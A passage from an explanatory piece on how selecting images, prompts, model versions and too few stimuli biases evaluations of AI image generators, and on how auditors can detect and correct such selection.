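Bray and colleagues also used StyleGAN2 faces and FFHQ photographs, but drew 50 of each at random, without removing faces that had visible mistakes. The table compares their control group, which received no advice, with the two experiments on selected faces. For Nightingale and Farid, the first two rows combine the reanalysis's results by race, counting a quarter of the faces as White.

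| | Miller and colleagues: selected White faces | Nightingale and Farid: selected faces of several races | Bray and colleagues: random faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated faces judged real | 66% | about 55% | 48% |
| Photographs judged real | 51% | about 52% | 68% |
| Overall accuracy | 43% | 48% | 60% |

The hyperrealism disappears when the faces are chosen at random. If those faces resembled the whole collection, about two-thirds were White, so we would have expected at least some sign of the effect.

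More of the difference comes from the photographs than from the generated faces. Between the last two columns, the share of generated faces judged real falls by about 7 points, while the share of photographs judged real rises by about 17. This may be partly because Bray's participants were more inclined to answer "real", which raises accuracy on photographs and lowers it on generated faces. But that tendency leaves overall accuracy at 50% when people can't tell the two kinds apart, so it cannot explain the rise to 60%.

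The experiments differed in other ways. Bray's participants were mostly young Europeans and labelled only 20 faces each. They also had to explain every answer and mark the parts of the picture that had influenced them, which may have made them look more carefully. To measure the effect of selection alone, researchers would have to show random and selected faces to the same people.

Bray and colleagues also criticise Nightingale and Farid's second experiment, in which 219 new people studied examples of StyleGAN2's mistakes and learned after each answer whether it was right. Their accuracy was 59%, compared with 48.2% in the first experiment. But Nightingale and Farid had already removed the generated faces with obvious mistakes, so the lesson may have covered mistakes that rarely appeared in the test. Everyone received both the lesson and the feedback, so the experiment cannot show which one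 helped, and some of the gain could be due to the change of participants.

### What newer studies find

Not all newer generators produce hyperreal faces. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, showed 172 people 20 photographs and 20 faces from Adobe's Firefly, a diffusion model. Participants were right 65.5% of the time, judging about 74% of the photographs and 43% of the generated faces to be real. The portrait tests with ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 found even higher accuracy. But Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, report that people could not distinguish real photographs of familiar faces from generated ones.

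Ivory and colleagues took their photographs from the set that Nightingale and Farid had chosen. People judged those photographs real about half the time when they saw them among StyleGAN2 faces, but about three-quarters of the time when they saw them among Firefly faces. The generator may not fully explain the difference, because the later test used only 20 of the photographs, showed each for 2.75 seconds and began with labelled examples. But easily spotted fakes may also make people more confident that the other pictures are real.

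Something similar happens with sound. Ivory and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged real voices less real when heard alongside good voice clones than alongside cruder synthetic speech. Photographs and recordings therefore aren't a fixed standard across tests. If accuracy on photographs falls after researchers add a new model to a test, the new model may have made people more suspicious of everything.

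Removing visible mistakes leaves other giveaways that people can learn to notice. Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, trained 45 people to focus on their overall impression of a face. Dawel, Mah and colleagues, in *People can learn to spot AI faces*, explain that participants rated around 100 faces for distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. The researchers told them which faces were AI-generated, but not how these six qualities differed between AI-generated and real faces.

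Before and after the training, participants tried to pick the one generated face out of three. None of these faces had appeared in the training. Average accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, compared with 33% for guessing. Every participant improved, and a laboratory in Canada obtained equally strong results. A separate control study found that merely taking the test twice did not explain the gain.

People may therefore score poorly on screened faces because they haven't yet learned what to look for, rather than because the faces are indistinguishable from photographs. Researchers who remove every extra ear and warped earring may still leave other signs that identify the generator. In Macdonald's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* (2026), Dawel suggests that general impressions are more useful than visible flaws, partly because fraudsters may avoid flawed pictures.

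The training used only faces from StyleGAN3, a later version of the same model, and Dawel and colleagues say they don't yet know whether it would work for other generators. The Firefly results suggest it might not. StyleGAN faces tend to be less distinctive than real ones, but participants rated the Firefly faces as slightly *more* distinctive than the photographs, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale. Someone who had learned from StyleGAN3 to suspect less distinctive faces could therefore have been misled.

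## When the choice of prompts favours one model over another

People often use these tests to decide which of two models is better. The choice of prompts biases the comparison when it helps one model more than the other. If easy prompts raise both models' fooling rates by ten points, both rates are too high, but the difference between them is still correct.

### When a bias cancels

The covariance formula from earlier also works for comparisons. Let r_A and r_B be the average fooling rates of models A and B on a given prompt, and let s be the prompt's chance of entering the test. If both models get the same prompts, then

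bias in A's lead = Cov(r_A − r_B, s) / E[s]

The bias depends only on whether the prompts that suit A better than B are more likely to be in the test. The difficulty of the prompts doesn't matter in itself. Using the same prompts for both models also reduces the effect of chance on the comparison, because an unusually hard prompt tends to lower both models' scores.

In the following example, users want equal numbers of portraits and group scenes, but one research team tests mostly portraits.

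| | Portraits | Groups | Half portraits | 80% portraits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate of model A | 60% | 20% | 40% | 52% |
| Fooling rate of model B | 50% | 40% | 45% | 48% |

Model B is ahead by five points with the users' mix of prompts, and model A is ahead by four with the team's. The two models tie when two-thirds of the prompts are for portraits, so any team that uses a larger share will conclude that A is better. That conclusion is correct for a photographer who needs only portraits.

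The ranking can flip here because each model is better at one kind of picture. If A were better at both, B could not come out ahead when both models were tested on the same mix, but it could if they were tested on different mixes. Suppose A scores 60% on portraits and 40% on groups, while B scores 55% and 35%. If portraits make up 30% of A's test images and 75% of B's, A scores 46% overall and B scores 50%. The share of portraits varied just as much between models in the set used by Kamali and colleagues, so they compared their three models on portraits alone.

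Picking the best outputs can also change a ranking. On those portraits, Midjourney looked slightly the least realistic, but curation had helped it much less than it helped the other two models. Adding each model's gain back to its detection accuracy gives about 84% for Midjourney, 91% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Firefly, which makes Midjourney the most realistic of the three. This calculation is rough because the gains come from 39 prompts that were not all for portraits.

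### Attractive faces

Many comparisons ask people which of two pictures they prefer, without asking whether either looks real. With portraits, people may simply prefer the better-looking face. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested this by asking 47 people to each rank 20 sets of four faces. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were photographs of celebrities and the rest came from a diffusion model that makes faces in the same style. Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". All of them then rated how attractive each face was, from 0 to 100.

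To separate attractiveness from image quality, the team looked at which of the two photographs in each set people ranked higher. Neither photograph contained a generator's mistakes, so their quality should have been similar. People still tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, whether the instructions asked about quality (p = 0.0018) or aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The tendency was weaker when the instructions asked about quality (p = 0.028).

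The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the evidence. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so they may have given high ratings to faces they had just put first. Good lighting could also make both the person and the photograph look better. Ratings from a separate group of people would solve the first problem but not the second.

Mannering and colleagues then used the participants' choices to simulate a leaderboard. Public leaderboards for image generators often use Elo ratings, in which the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser. The larger the gap in points between two models, the more often the leader is expected to win. The team ran 10,000 simulations for each of two selections of faces. The table gives the average results, with the average attractiveness ratings in brackets.

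| Faces in the comparison | Asked about quality | Asked about aesthetic preference | All participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less attractive photographs (34) and more attractive generated faces (68) | Generated faces lead by 117 | Generated faces lead by 131 | Generated faces lead by 124 |
| More attractive photographs (64) and less attractive generated faces (54) | Generated faces lead by 3 | Photographs lead by 24 | Photographs lead by 12 |

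A lead of 124 Elo points means winning about two comparisons in three. In the second row, both the lead and the difference in attractiveness are much smaller, with the generated faces ahead by 10 points of attractiveness rather than 34. If the lead grows linearly with that difference, each point of attractiveness adds about three Elo points, and the generated faces would still lead by about 19 Elo points if both groups were equally attractive.

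This supports the team's view that attractiveness largely decided the winner. It gives less support to the claim that people chose attractive faces despite their lower image quality, because the participants may not have noticed any difference. The team assumes that the photographs were the better images. As evidence, it reports that a detection program rated the generated faces as more likely to be fake in 87 of the 100 sets, but a program can pick up traces that people don't see.

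The team chose the faces in the simulations to differ in attractiveness, so the results show that a leaderboard could be distorted in this way, but not how distorted any real leaderboard is.

### Reward models with the same preference

A reward model is a program that learns from people's choices to predict which images they will prefer. Developers use reward models to compare and train image generators. To find out what affects these models' scores, Mannering and colleagues used software to alter 100 faces, changing one feature at a time, such as hair colour or attractiveness, to make 16,000 images. Of 40 features, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score for four of the five reward models they tested. The correlations were 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS.

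For the fifth, ImageReward, the correlation with attractiveness was 0.30, and three other features ranked higher. It was trained on the choices of people instructed to consider fidelity, harmlessness and how well the image matched the text, which might explain the weaker effect. Attractiveness was not among the top five features for two scoring programs that were not trained on human preferences.

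Software that makes a face more attractive may change other things too, such as the sharpness of the image. However, HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness (0.35) in each of two collections of real photographs, where editing could not be the cause.

Changing a single word of the prompt can reverse how reward models rank two generators. The team asked Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, for an attractive face, then gave OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, from 2026, a blurred copy of the result and asked for an unattractive one. All four reward models gave a higher score to the older model's picture, although its irises were misshapen and its skin was too smooth. This is only one pair, made as an illustration, but its scores don't reflect that GPT-Image-2 is a far better generator.

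Training a generator to score well with a reward model may also give it an advantage on portrait prompts. In one experiment, the team gave the generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its starting noise to get higher scores from the reward model HPSv2.1. As the scores rose, the pictures moved further from what the prompt asked for, and the predicted attractiveness of the faces increased from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. In August 2026, the team checked the 18 freely downloadable models on a major image leaderboard and found that developers had trained at least ten of them on human preferences.

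An adjustment to the scores can remove much of the bias. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, it cut the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score from 0.33 to 0.09. But the adjustment requires a second program to judge attractiveness, and that program has its own biases.

It is less clear whether attractive faces also raise the fooling rate. Mannering and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Makowski and colleagues in which people briefly viewed real faces, believing some were generated, and more often judged the attractive ones real. Miller and colleagues found the reverse after controlling for other qualities, such as how familiar a face seemed.

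### Prompts written by the developer

Some of the best-known prompt sets came from developers who were introducing their own models. Researchers had mostly tested image generators on captions from photograph collections, which describe ordinary scenes and are seldom difficult to illustrate. In May 2022, a team at Google published an image generator called Imagen with DrawBench, a set of about 200 prompts in 11 categories. People who compared the results preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 and several other models. A month later, another Google team published a generator called Parti with PartiPrompts, a set of more than 1,600 prompts.

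The developers had a good reason to write new prompts, since the old captions were too easy to show what their models could do. But people who have spent months on a problem are likely to write prompts about it. Imagen's main innovation was to use a large language model to interpret the prompt, and DrawBench included categories for rare words, misspellings and long descriptions. These prompts would have done little to reveal a rival's advantage in rendering natural-looking skin. However, DrawBench also borrowed prompts from the developers of DALL-E and from critics of DALL-E 2, which made it less one-sided.

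Publishing the prompts also helps because anyone can then run them on other models and report the results for each category. Readers can't do this if a developer keeps the prompts private or reports only some of the categories.

Research on time-series forecasting, which predicts future values of things like electricity demand from past ones, shows how much a choice of categories could matter. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ranked 13 forecasting methods on 13 standard datasets, then looked for selections of datasets that would make each method look good. With just four datasets, a typical number for papers in the field, they could make six of the 13 methods (46%) come first and ten (77%) finish in the top three.

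There are 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13, so a method doesn't have to be very good to do well on at least one selection. There are 330 ways to choose four of DrawBench's 11 categories. Image models may be more consistent across categories than forecasting methods are across datasets, so the percentages could be different. But in the earlier tests, one generator did best on faces and another on animals, which suggests that the choice of categories could also favour one image model over another.

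Roque and colleagues also found that using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%. They count a small random selection as cherry-picking if it is unrepresentative, so this risk applies to honest researchers too.

Careful selection of test data can make even a bad method look good. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) demonstrates this with a deliberately silly way of comparing two time series, which discards the first quarter of each and applies the standard method to the rest. The silly method beat the standard one on all 20 datasets reported, but did badly on the whole archive. The paper points out that an outsider usually can't tell whether researchers chose a subset before or after seeing the results.

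Researchers can check for this problem by seeing whether their rankings change when they use different prompts. *EvalGIM* (2024), a software library for testing image generators, includes tools for checking how robust a ranking is and for comparing results across prompt styles.

### When a prompt set gets old

A prompt set can become less useful even if nobody changes it. If every model succeeds on a prompt, that prompt no longer helps to distinguish them, and the ranking depends on the remaining prompts. Suppose a set has equal numbers of prompts about colours, counting and positions. Once all the leading models get the colours and positions right, the set in effect tests only counting, and a model that is slightly better at counting will come first, whatever its other weaknesses.

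Automatic marking can also introduce errors. GenEval, a widely used prompt set, comes with software that checks whether a picture shows the right objects, colours, numbers and positions. *EPIC* (2026), which introduces a method for making image generators follow complicated prompts more closely, describes the original GenEval as "substantially saturated" and affected by drift, meaning that the checker has become unreliable for newer images. The EPIC team had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 re-examine 227 of EPIC's pictures that the checker had failed, and it judged that 190 of them (84%) met the requirements.

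The team therefore relied mainly on GenEval 2, which Kamath and colleagues released in 2025 to deal with drift. That seems sensible, but the audit doesn't show that the old test had ranked the methods wrongly. EPIC had scored lower than two rivals on the original GenEval, and the checker may have rejected just as many of the rivals' good pictures. If so, the mistakes would largely cancel out in the comparison. To find out, the team would need to audit the rivals' failures as well, along with pictures that the checker had passed, since some of those could be wrong.

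### Choosing which models to enter

Visitors, not developers, choose the prompts on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models. They see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The organisation behind Chatbot Arena runs a similar leaderboard for image generators. But developers can still choose which versions of a model to enter and which scores to publish.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these votes from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions of their models privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a leaderboard for models that interpret images. The team found no private versions from academic laboratories.

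The researchers entered two identical copies of a model under different names to see how much luck affects scores. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a 17-point gap is not surprising. If Meta's 27 versions had been identical, with equally uncertain scores, the highest score would have been about 20 points too high on average through luck alone.

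They also entered two versions of a larger model, both strong candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models ranked between them. Some of that difference may be real, because one version may have suited Arena visitors better. A company that picks the better version and releases it has improved its product, at least for that audience. But the Arena did not guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

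In the paper's simulation, a weaker family of models could overtake a stronger one if its developer tested several versions and the rival's developer entered only one. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the gain, giving about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

Companies also learn what visitors ask from private testing. When Singh and colleagues entered three versions instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. Companies that run more private tests can therefore benefit from training on Arena data as well as from selection.

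Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which makes models that compete on the Arena. They disclose this, and say that Cohere had entered no private versions before these experiments. Above all, they recommend that the Arena publish every score, including those of private versions. The findings concern language models, and the Arena may have changed its rules since April 2025. But any leaderboard based on votes, including one for images, is open to the same kind of selection.

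### Comparing old models with new ones

Measuring progress also means comparing models, and using different prompts or selecting images differently for each generation can distort the comparison. Das reports that detection accuracy fell from 71% for early Midjourney models to 54% for models released since 2025. To interpret this drop, we need to know how the researchers chose the images for each period, which we can't learn from the two percentages alone.

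The earlier estimates for Stable Diffusion put the gain from keeping the best of five attempts at 8 to 15 points. If a study used first attempts for old models and the best of five for new ones, selection could produce about half to nearly all of a 17-point drop. The effect would be smaller if newer models' outputs vary less. If the study instead picked the best images from the old models and used unselected images from the new ones, the true improvement would be larger than 17 points.

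The earlier figure also covers only one company's models, while the later one covers recent models in general. If early versions of Midjourney already had the artificial style that Kamali and colleagues noticed in 2024, people may have recognised Midjourney's images more easily than those from other generators of the time, and the drop for a typical generator would be smaller.

Using the same selection rule for both generations is fairer but doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose researchers make 20 images per prompt and show judges one convincing image whenever there is one. The table shows how their results change as the model improves, assuming every prompt has the same chance of success.

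| Share of all outputs that are convincing | Improvement in ordinary outputs | Share of test images that are convincing | Improvement in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.1% to 1% | 0.9 points | From 2% to 18% | 16 points |
| From 1% to 10% | 9 points | From 18% to 88% | 70 points |
| From 10% to 50% | 40 points | From 88% to almost 100% | 12 points |

While convincing images are rare, the curated test greatly exaggerates how fast ordinary outputs are improving. Once nearly every prompt has a convincing image to select, the score has little room left to rise and doesn't reflect most of the later progress. In the last row, a user's chance of getting a convincing picture on the first attempt rises from one in ten to one in two, but the test result barely changes.

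The same thing happens when fooling rates vary continuously. Suppose an old model has an average fooling rate of 25% and a new one has 45%. Suppose also that picking the best images adds 20 points for the old model but only 5 for the new one, because the new model's outputs are more consistent. The curated rates are then 45% and 50%, so the new model appears to be only 5 points better instead of 20.

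Someone worried about forgers who sort through many attempts may reasonably care more about curated images, and by that measure progress has slowed. For everyone else, the first attempts are more informative. Researchers can often run older models whose files are public, so they can give old and new models the same prompts, keep the first image from each, and show them all to the same judges.

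## How evaluators detect a favourable selection

The rejected images are usually no longer available when an auditor asks for them, so the auditor has to rely on the researchers' records and the model itself. Some checks can reveal that the researchers picked the best outputs, and others that they picked the easiest subjects, but no single check can reveal both.

### Reconstructing the selection

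The auditor first asks how many outputs the researchers made, how many they kept, who chose them and by what rule. The auditor also asks whether the researchers dropped any images after seeing the judges' answers, because they would then have known how each exclusion changed the result.

Kamali and colleagues disclosed enough for readers to follow their generated images through the main experiment.

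| Stage | Generated images left | Rule for keeping an image | Did the choice come after the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | Over 3,000 | None | No |
| Shown to judges | 450 | Not obviously AI-generated at first glance | Possibly |
| Counted in the averages | 382 | Accuracy of 90% or less | Yes |
| Examined for types of mistake | 218 | Accuracy below 80% | Yes |

The second row is marked "possibly" because the team added and removed images while the experiment was running, so early answers could have influenced which images stayed. The team acknowledges that its choices introduced some selection bias. It also published the answers, so anyone can put the excluded images back and recalculate the averages.

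Numbers like these limit how large the bias can be, but the limits are wide when most of the outputs are missing. With the easiest images put back, the 450 kept images had a fooling rate of about 21%. The rate for all 3,000 would be about 3% if the other 2,550 fooled nobody, and 88% if they fooled everybody. We can reasonably assume that the rejected images were no more convincing than the kept ones, which lowers the upper limit to 21%, but we can't tell from the records alone where between 3% and 21% the true rate lies. If the team had kept 2,850 of the 3,000 images, with the same fooling rate, the limits would have been 20% and 25% even without that assumption.

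*Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs*, a 2023 paper, found in a user study that researchers assume authors cherry-pick the images they publish. Relatively few authors had released large unselected sets. Readers who assume cherry-picking can discount what they see, but they don't know by how much, and they will also discount images that weren't cherry-picked.

Testers sometimes reuse a selection that someone else made. *T2VEval* (2025), a test for video generators, has 148 prompts, 48 of which come from the demonstrations that OpenAI published for its video model Sora. If OpenAI chose prompts on which Sora did well, about a third of the test favours Sora, even though the testers had no stake in the result.

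Removing test items after models have answered them can still be legitimate. Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, removed about 15% of the prompts from its image leaderboard after people had voted on the results. The removed prompts included requests for a text-only résumé or a video, and one that consisted only of the words "Random sfw". After the removal, the best models' scores rose and weaker models' scores fell.

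We would expect this even if the filter was fair. Suppose a model wins 70% of votes against a rival on sensible prompts, but 15% of all prompts make no sense and people vote on those at random. The model then wins 67% overall, and its lead falls from about 147 Elo points to 123. Removing the senseless prompts restores the lead. An auditor would mainly check whether the rule depended on which model had won, and Arena's filter judged only the prompts.

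### Running the prompts again

Next, the auditor runs the published prompts with new seeds and shows the published and new images to the same judges, without saying which are which. A simple rank test then works as follows:

1. Suppose the researchers published the first image they got from a prompt. That image and 19 new ones are then 20 random draws from the same model and prompt.
2. Only chance decides which of the 20 gets the highest fooling rate, so each is equally likely to come first.
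3. The published image therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of beating all 19 new ones.

If it does beat them all, the researchers either got lucky or picked favourable images. The test works even if fooling rates don't follow a bell curve, but each image needs the same number of judges, and the auditor has to break ties at random.

For one Stable Diffusion prompt, the picture that Kamali and colleagues originally kept had a detection accuracy of 37%, while the most convincing of the twelve new ones had 42%. A picture chosen at random would be more convincing than twelve others one time in 13, so this result alone would be weak evidence of selection, but the team had already disclosed that it selected its pictures.

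One prompt is seldom enough to detect a favourable selection. If a researcher with perfect judgement published the best of five attempts, that image would beat all 19 new images only 5 times in 24 (21%), so an auditor who relied on a single prompt would miss the selection about four times in five.

With ten prompts, the auditor can calculate the share of new images that each published image beats, then average the ten shares. If the published images were random draws, the average would be near 50% and would exceed 66% only about one time in 20. If each were the best of five attempts, the average would be about 83%, so the auditor would almost always notice the selection. These figures assume that enough judges rate each image to rank the images accurately.

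A high average means that the published images are more convincing than those the auditor gets from the same prompts, which can happen for several reasons. The researchers may have made many images per prompt and kept the best. They may have tried hundreds of prompts once each and published the few that turned out well, which also favours lucky seeds. Or they may have used a different setting, such as stronger guidance.

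An average near 50% doesn't rule out a favourable choice of prompts, because the new images come from the same prompts.

If the researchers also published their seeds and settings, and the model is freely available, the auditor can try to recreate the exact pictures. A clear mismatch would suggest that someone retouched a picture or misreported the settings.

### Comparing the subjects with real use

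To check the choice of prompts, an auditor needs to know what people ask for. Arena sorted more than 4 million prompts from its users into seven categories. About 43% asked for photorealistic or cinematic images, and about 10% for 3D modelling. Models ranked differently in different categories. On 28 January 2026, Qwen-image-2512 was 13th overall but sixth for portraits, so a test of portraits alone would have flattered it. These rankings reflect which pictures people preferred, not which ones they took for photographs.

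*DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022) also records real use, with 14 million prompts and the images they produced. For video, *VideoUFO* (Wang, 2025) identified 1,291 topics in a collection of about a million real users' prompts.

If the mix of subjects in a test differs from real use, the auditor can reweight the result by multiplying the fooling rate for each kind of image by that kind's share of real use, then adding the products. Here is an example with an invented test of 100 images.

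| Kind of image | Fooling rate | Number in the test | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 50% | 80 | 30% |
| Groups of people | 30% | 15 | 40% |
| Scenes with text | 10% | 5 | 30% |

The test reports a fooling rate of 45%. Reweighting gives 0.3 × 50% + 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% = 30%.

The corrected figure is less precise because five text scenes now make up 30% of the result, each counting 16 times as much as a portrait. As a rule of thumb, survey statisticians estimate the effective sample size by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of the squared weights. By that rule, the 100 images give only about as much precision as 34 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also can't supply missing kinds of image or undo the selection of the best portraits.

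The calculation also needs categories that don't overlap. Arena's categories overlap, since a prompt for a shop's logo can count as both commercial design and text rendering. An auditor would have to weight each combination of categories or weight every prompt individually. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) weights individual prompts for programming tasks, to predict a language model's score on a new test from its answers to an old one. Software estimates how probable each prompt is in each test, and the ratio of these probabilities determines the prompt's weight. The same approach could work for image prompts, but only if the software detects the features that make an image hard to generate.

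Records of real use are also selective. People who visit a leaderboard to compare models may ask for harder or stranger things than people who need a picture. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) draws on prompts that leaderboard users submitted between January and March 2026, and describes results on random samples of them as an unbiased estimate for real-world prompts. But the team had first removed sexual content, personal information and invalid requests, so the estimate applies to the remaining prompts. The paper's main test uses 310 prompts chosen because they were long and complicated, so a model's score on it should be lower than in ordinary use.

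*EvalMuse-40K* (2024) shows another way a selection can mislead. Its team had OpenAI's GPT-4 label 100,000 random prompts from *DiffusionDB* by subject, style and the relationships they described. The team wanted a selection that reflected the overall distribution of prompts, but also sampled to balance the categories. If people ask for portraits ten times as often as for vehicles, a selection with equal numbers of both overrepresents vehicles. A balanced selection is useful for comparing categories, but evaluators need to reweight the results before calling them typical.

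### Leaving out one group at a time

When nobody knows the true mix of subjects, the auditor can still find out how much it matters by leaving out one group of images at a time and recalculating the result. Suppose two models have been tested on equal numbers of five kinds of image, and model A leads by an average of 1.6 points.

| Kind of image | A's lead on this kind | A's overall lead without it |
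|---|---|---|
| Portraits | +12 points | −1.0 points |
| Groups of people | −2 points | +2.5 points |
| Animals | +1 point | +1.8 points |
| Buildings | −1 point | +2.3 points |
| Scenes with text | −2 points | +2.5 points |

A stays ahead if any of the other four kinds is removed, but falls behind if portraits are removed. The test is therefore evidence that A is better at portraits, but it gives little reason to prefer A for anything else.

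Some results pass this check. If we give equal weight to the four types of scene that Kamali and colleagues used, accuracy on generated images averages 74.9%. Leaving out any one type gives an average between 74.1% and 75.6%, so the mix of scenes hardly affects their overall result. But all their generated images showed people, so the check can't show how well judges would do with landscapes. It also can't detect a selection that raised every group's result by the same amount.

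An auditor can also group prompts by source instead of subject. In *T2VEval*, an auditor could leave out the 48 prompts from Sora's demonstrations and see whether Sora's position changed. This check requires separate results for each group, and Runway, for example, gave none for its clips of nature.

Repeating an analysis after removing items at random is a good way to check whether a test has too few prompts, but it can't detect a biased set, because a random part of a biased set is usually biased in the same direction. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) tests how much a model's pictures of a given thing, such as apples or buildings, vary. To check whether the test was large enough, the paper repeats the analysis after randomly removing some of these things, leaving 74, 64, 54 and finally 24. As the set shrank, fewer differences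 between models remained statistically significant, and a drastically smaller set could no longer separate Google's Imagen 3 from Imagen 2.5.

An auditor can also search for the few votes whose removal would change the result most. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) did this for several leaderboards and found that removing as little as 0.003% of the votes could change which language model came first. When two models are almost tied, a handful of votes decides the order, so the lead means little, and this sensitivity doesn't mean anyone tampered with the votes.

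### Why thousands of judges cannot rescue ten images

A large number of judges doesn't make up for a shortage of images, though it makes a test look authoritative. Suppose the fooling rates of a model's images have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If researchers draw ten images at random, their average fooling rate will typically miss the true mean by 15 / √10, or about 4.7 points. Even if a million judges measured those ten rates perfectly, the error would still be 4.7 points. With 450 images, it would be 0.7 points.

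A standard deviation of fifteen points is realistic. Kamali and colleagues give a confidence interval of 74% to 77% for average accuracy across their generated images, which implies roughly that value.

To account for both sources of chance, statisticians treat judges and images as random factors, meaning that both are samples from larger populations. In the simplest version, judge i's answer to image j is

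answer = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here the answer is 1 for "real" and 0 for "generated", and μ is the true mean fooling rate. The term aᵢ is judge i's general tendency to answer "real", bⱼ is how much more or less convincing image j is than average, and eᵢⱼ is everything else. For yes-or-no answers, researchers usually apply the same idea to the logarithm of the odds, but the simple version shows what matters. If n judges each see all m images, then

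standard error² = σ_b² / m + σ_a² / n + σ_e² / (m × n)

Adding judges shrinks the second and third terms but not the first. The table uses 15 points for σ_b and plausible values of 10 for σ_a and 45 for σ_e.

| Images | Standard error with 100 judges | Standard error with 10,000 judges |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 points | 4.7 points |
| 100 | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |
| 450 | 1.2 points | 0.7 points |

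A test with 100 images and 100 judges is much more precise than one with ten images and 10,000 judges, and needs a tenth as many answers. Researchers who ignored the differences between images in the ten-image test would calculate a standard error of about 0.2 points, when the true one is 4.7.

Testing only a few images also makes it harder to detect differences between models. Suppose one model's true fooling rate is ten percentage points higher than another's, and researchers test ten images from each, made from different prompts. Their chance of finding a statistically significant difference is only about 30%, however many judges they recruit. With 50 images from each model, that chance can exceed 90%.

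Psychologists learned this from experiments on words. In 1973 Herbert Clark criticised his colleagues for drawing conclusions about language in general from tests of a few dozen words. He called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Coleman had raised the problem in 1964, with less effect. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, then simulated experiments to see how often the usual tests would find effects that weren't there. In extreme cases, an analysis that allowed for chance differences between participants but not between words, or the reverse, produced at least ten times as many false positives as it should have. When there was no real effect, a test meant to find one 5% of the time could find one half the time.

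The combined test that Clark recommended, min F′, had the opposite fault of missing real effects when words differed little. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny proposed mixed models as a more general solution. These models estimate the variation among participants and among stimuli together. They applied them to well-known experiments, including some that used photographs of people to represent whole racial groups, and showed that ignoring either kind of variation could seriously bias the analysis.

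The mistake has persisted. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, about brain-scanning experiments, observes that most researchers would object to a study comparing five very different people with five others, yet many make the same kind of comparison with stimuli. Avoiding the mistake is no longer difficult. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial that uses ratings of faces as an example, shows that including both factors takes no more work than including one.

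*From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments* describes a test in which people rated 18 pieces of music composed by humans, by AI or by both together. When the researchers added the pieces as a random factor, the results stayed the same, and the statistical model estimated no variation between pieces beyond what the other factors explained. This is reassuring, but 18 pieces are too few to show that such variation doesn't exist.

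A margin of error does not correct for a biased selection. It is calculated as if the test images were drawn at random, so it describes what would happen with other images chosen in the same way. If researchers pick 450 images, each the best of five attempts, they could report a fooling rate with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points even though the rate is 15 points higher than it would be for ordinary outputs.

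### Changing models, hidden prompts and missing results

Regeneration works best with models that anyone can download, because the files stay the same. A company can update a closed model at any time. If the new version is worse, honestly published images will look hand-picked next to the auditor's. If it is better, hand-picked images may look ordinary.

Outsiders may also have no access to the model. When Meta compared its video generator Movie Gen with Sora in 2024, it had to use the clips that OpenAI had published. According to *Movie Gen* (2024), Meta assumed that these were among Sora's best, so it made five clips for each of OpenAI's prompts and chose one by hand. Judges found Movie Gen's clips more realistic than Sora's, with a net win rate (wins minus losses) of 11.6%. Against three other generators, with unselected clips on both sides, its net win rate was between 37% and 62%.

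Comparing selected clips from both models was fairer than comparing Sora's best clips with Movie Gen's first attempts. But the team didn't know how many attempts OpenAI had made. By the earlier formula, picking the best of five gains about 60% as much as picking the best of 20, and about twice as much as picking the best of two. OpenAI had also chosen the prompts, possibly after seeing how well Sora handled them. The 11.6% could therefore be too low or too high.

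A system can change a prompt without the user's knowledge. *SafeSora* (2024) explains that people seldom describe a video in enough detail, so many systems add a step that expands the prompt. This can make a large difference. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) compares results from its image generator with and without such a step, and reports the greatest gain for pictures containing text. It suggests that the rewritten prompt helps by spelling out the exact words to appear in the picture.

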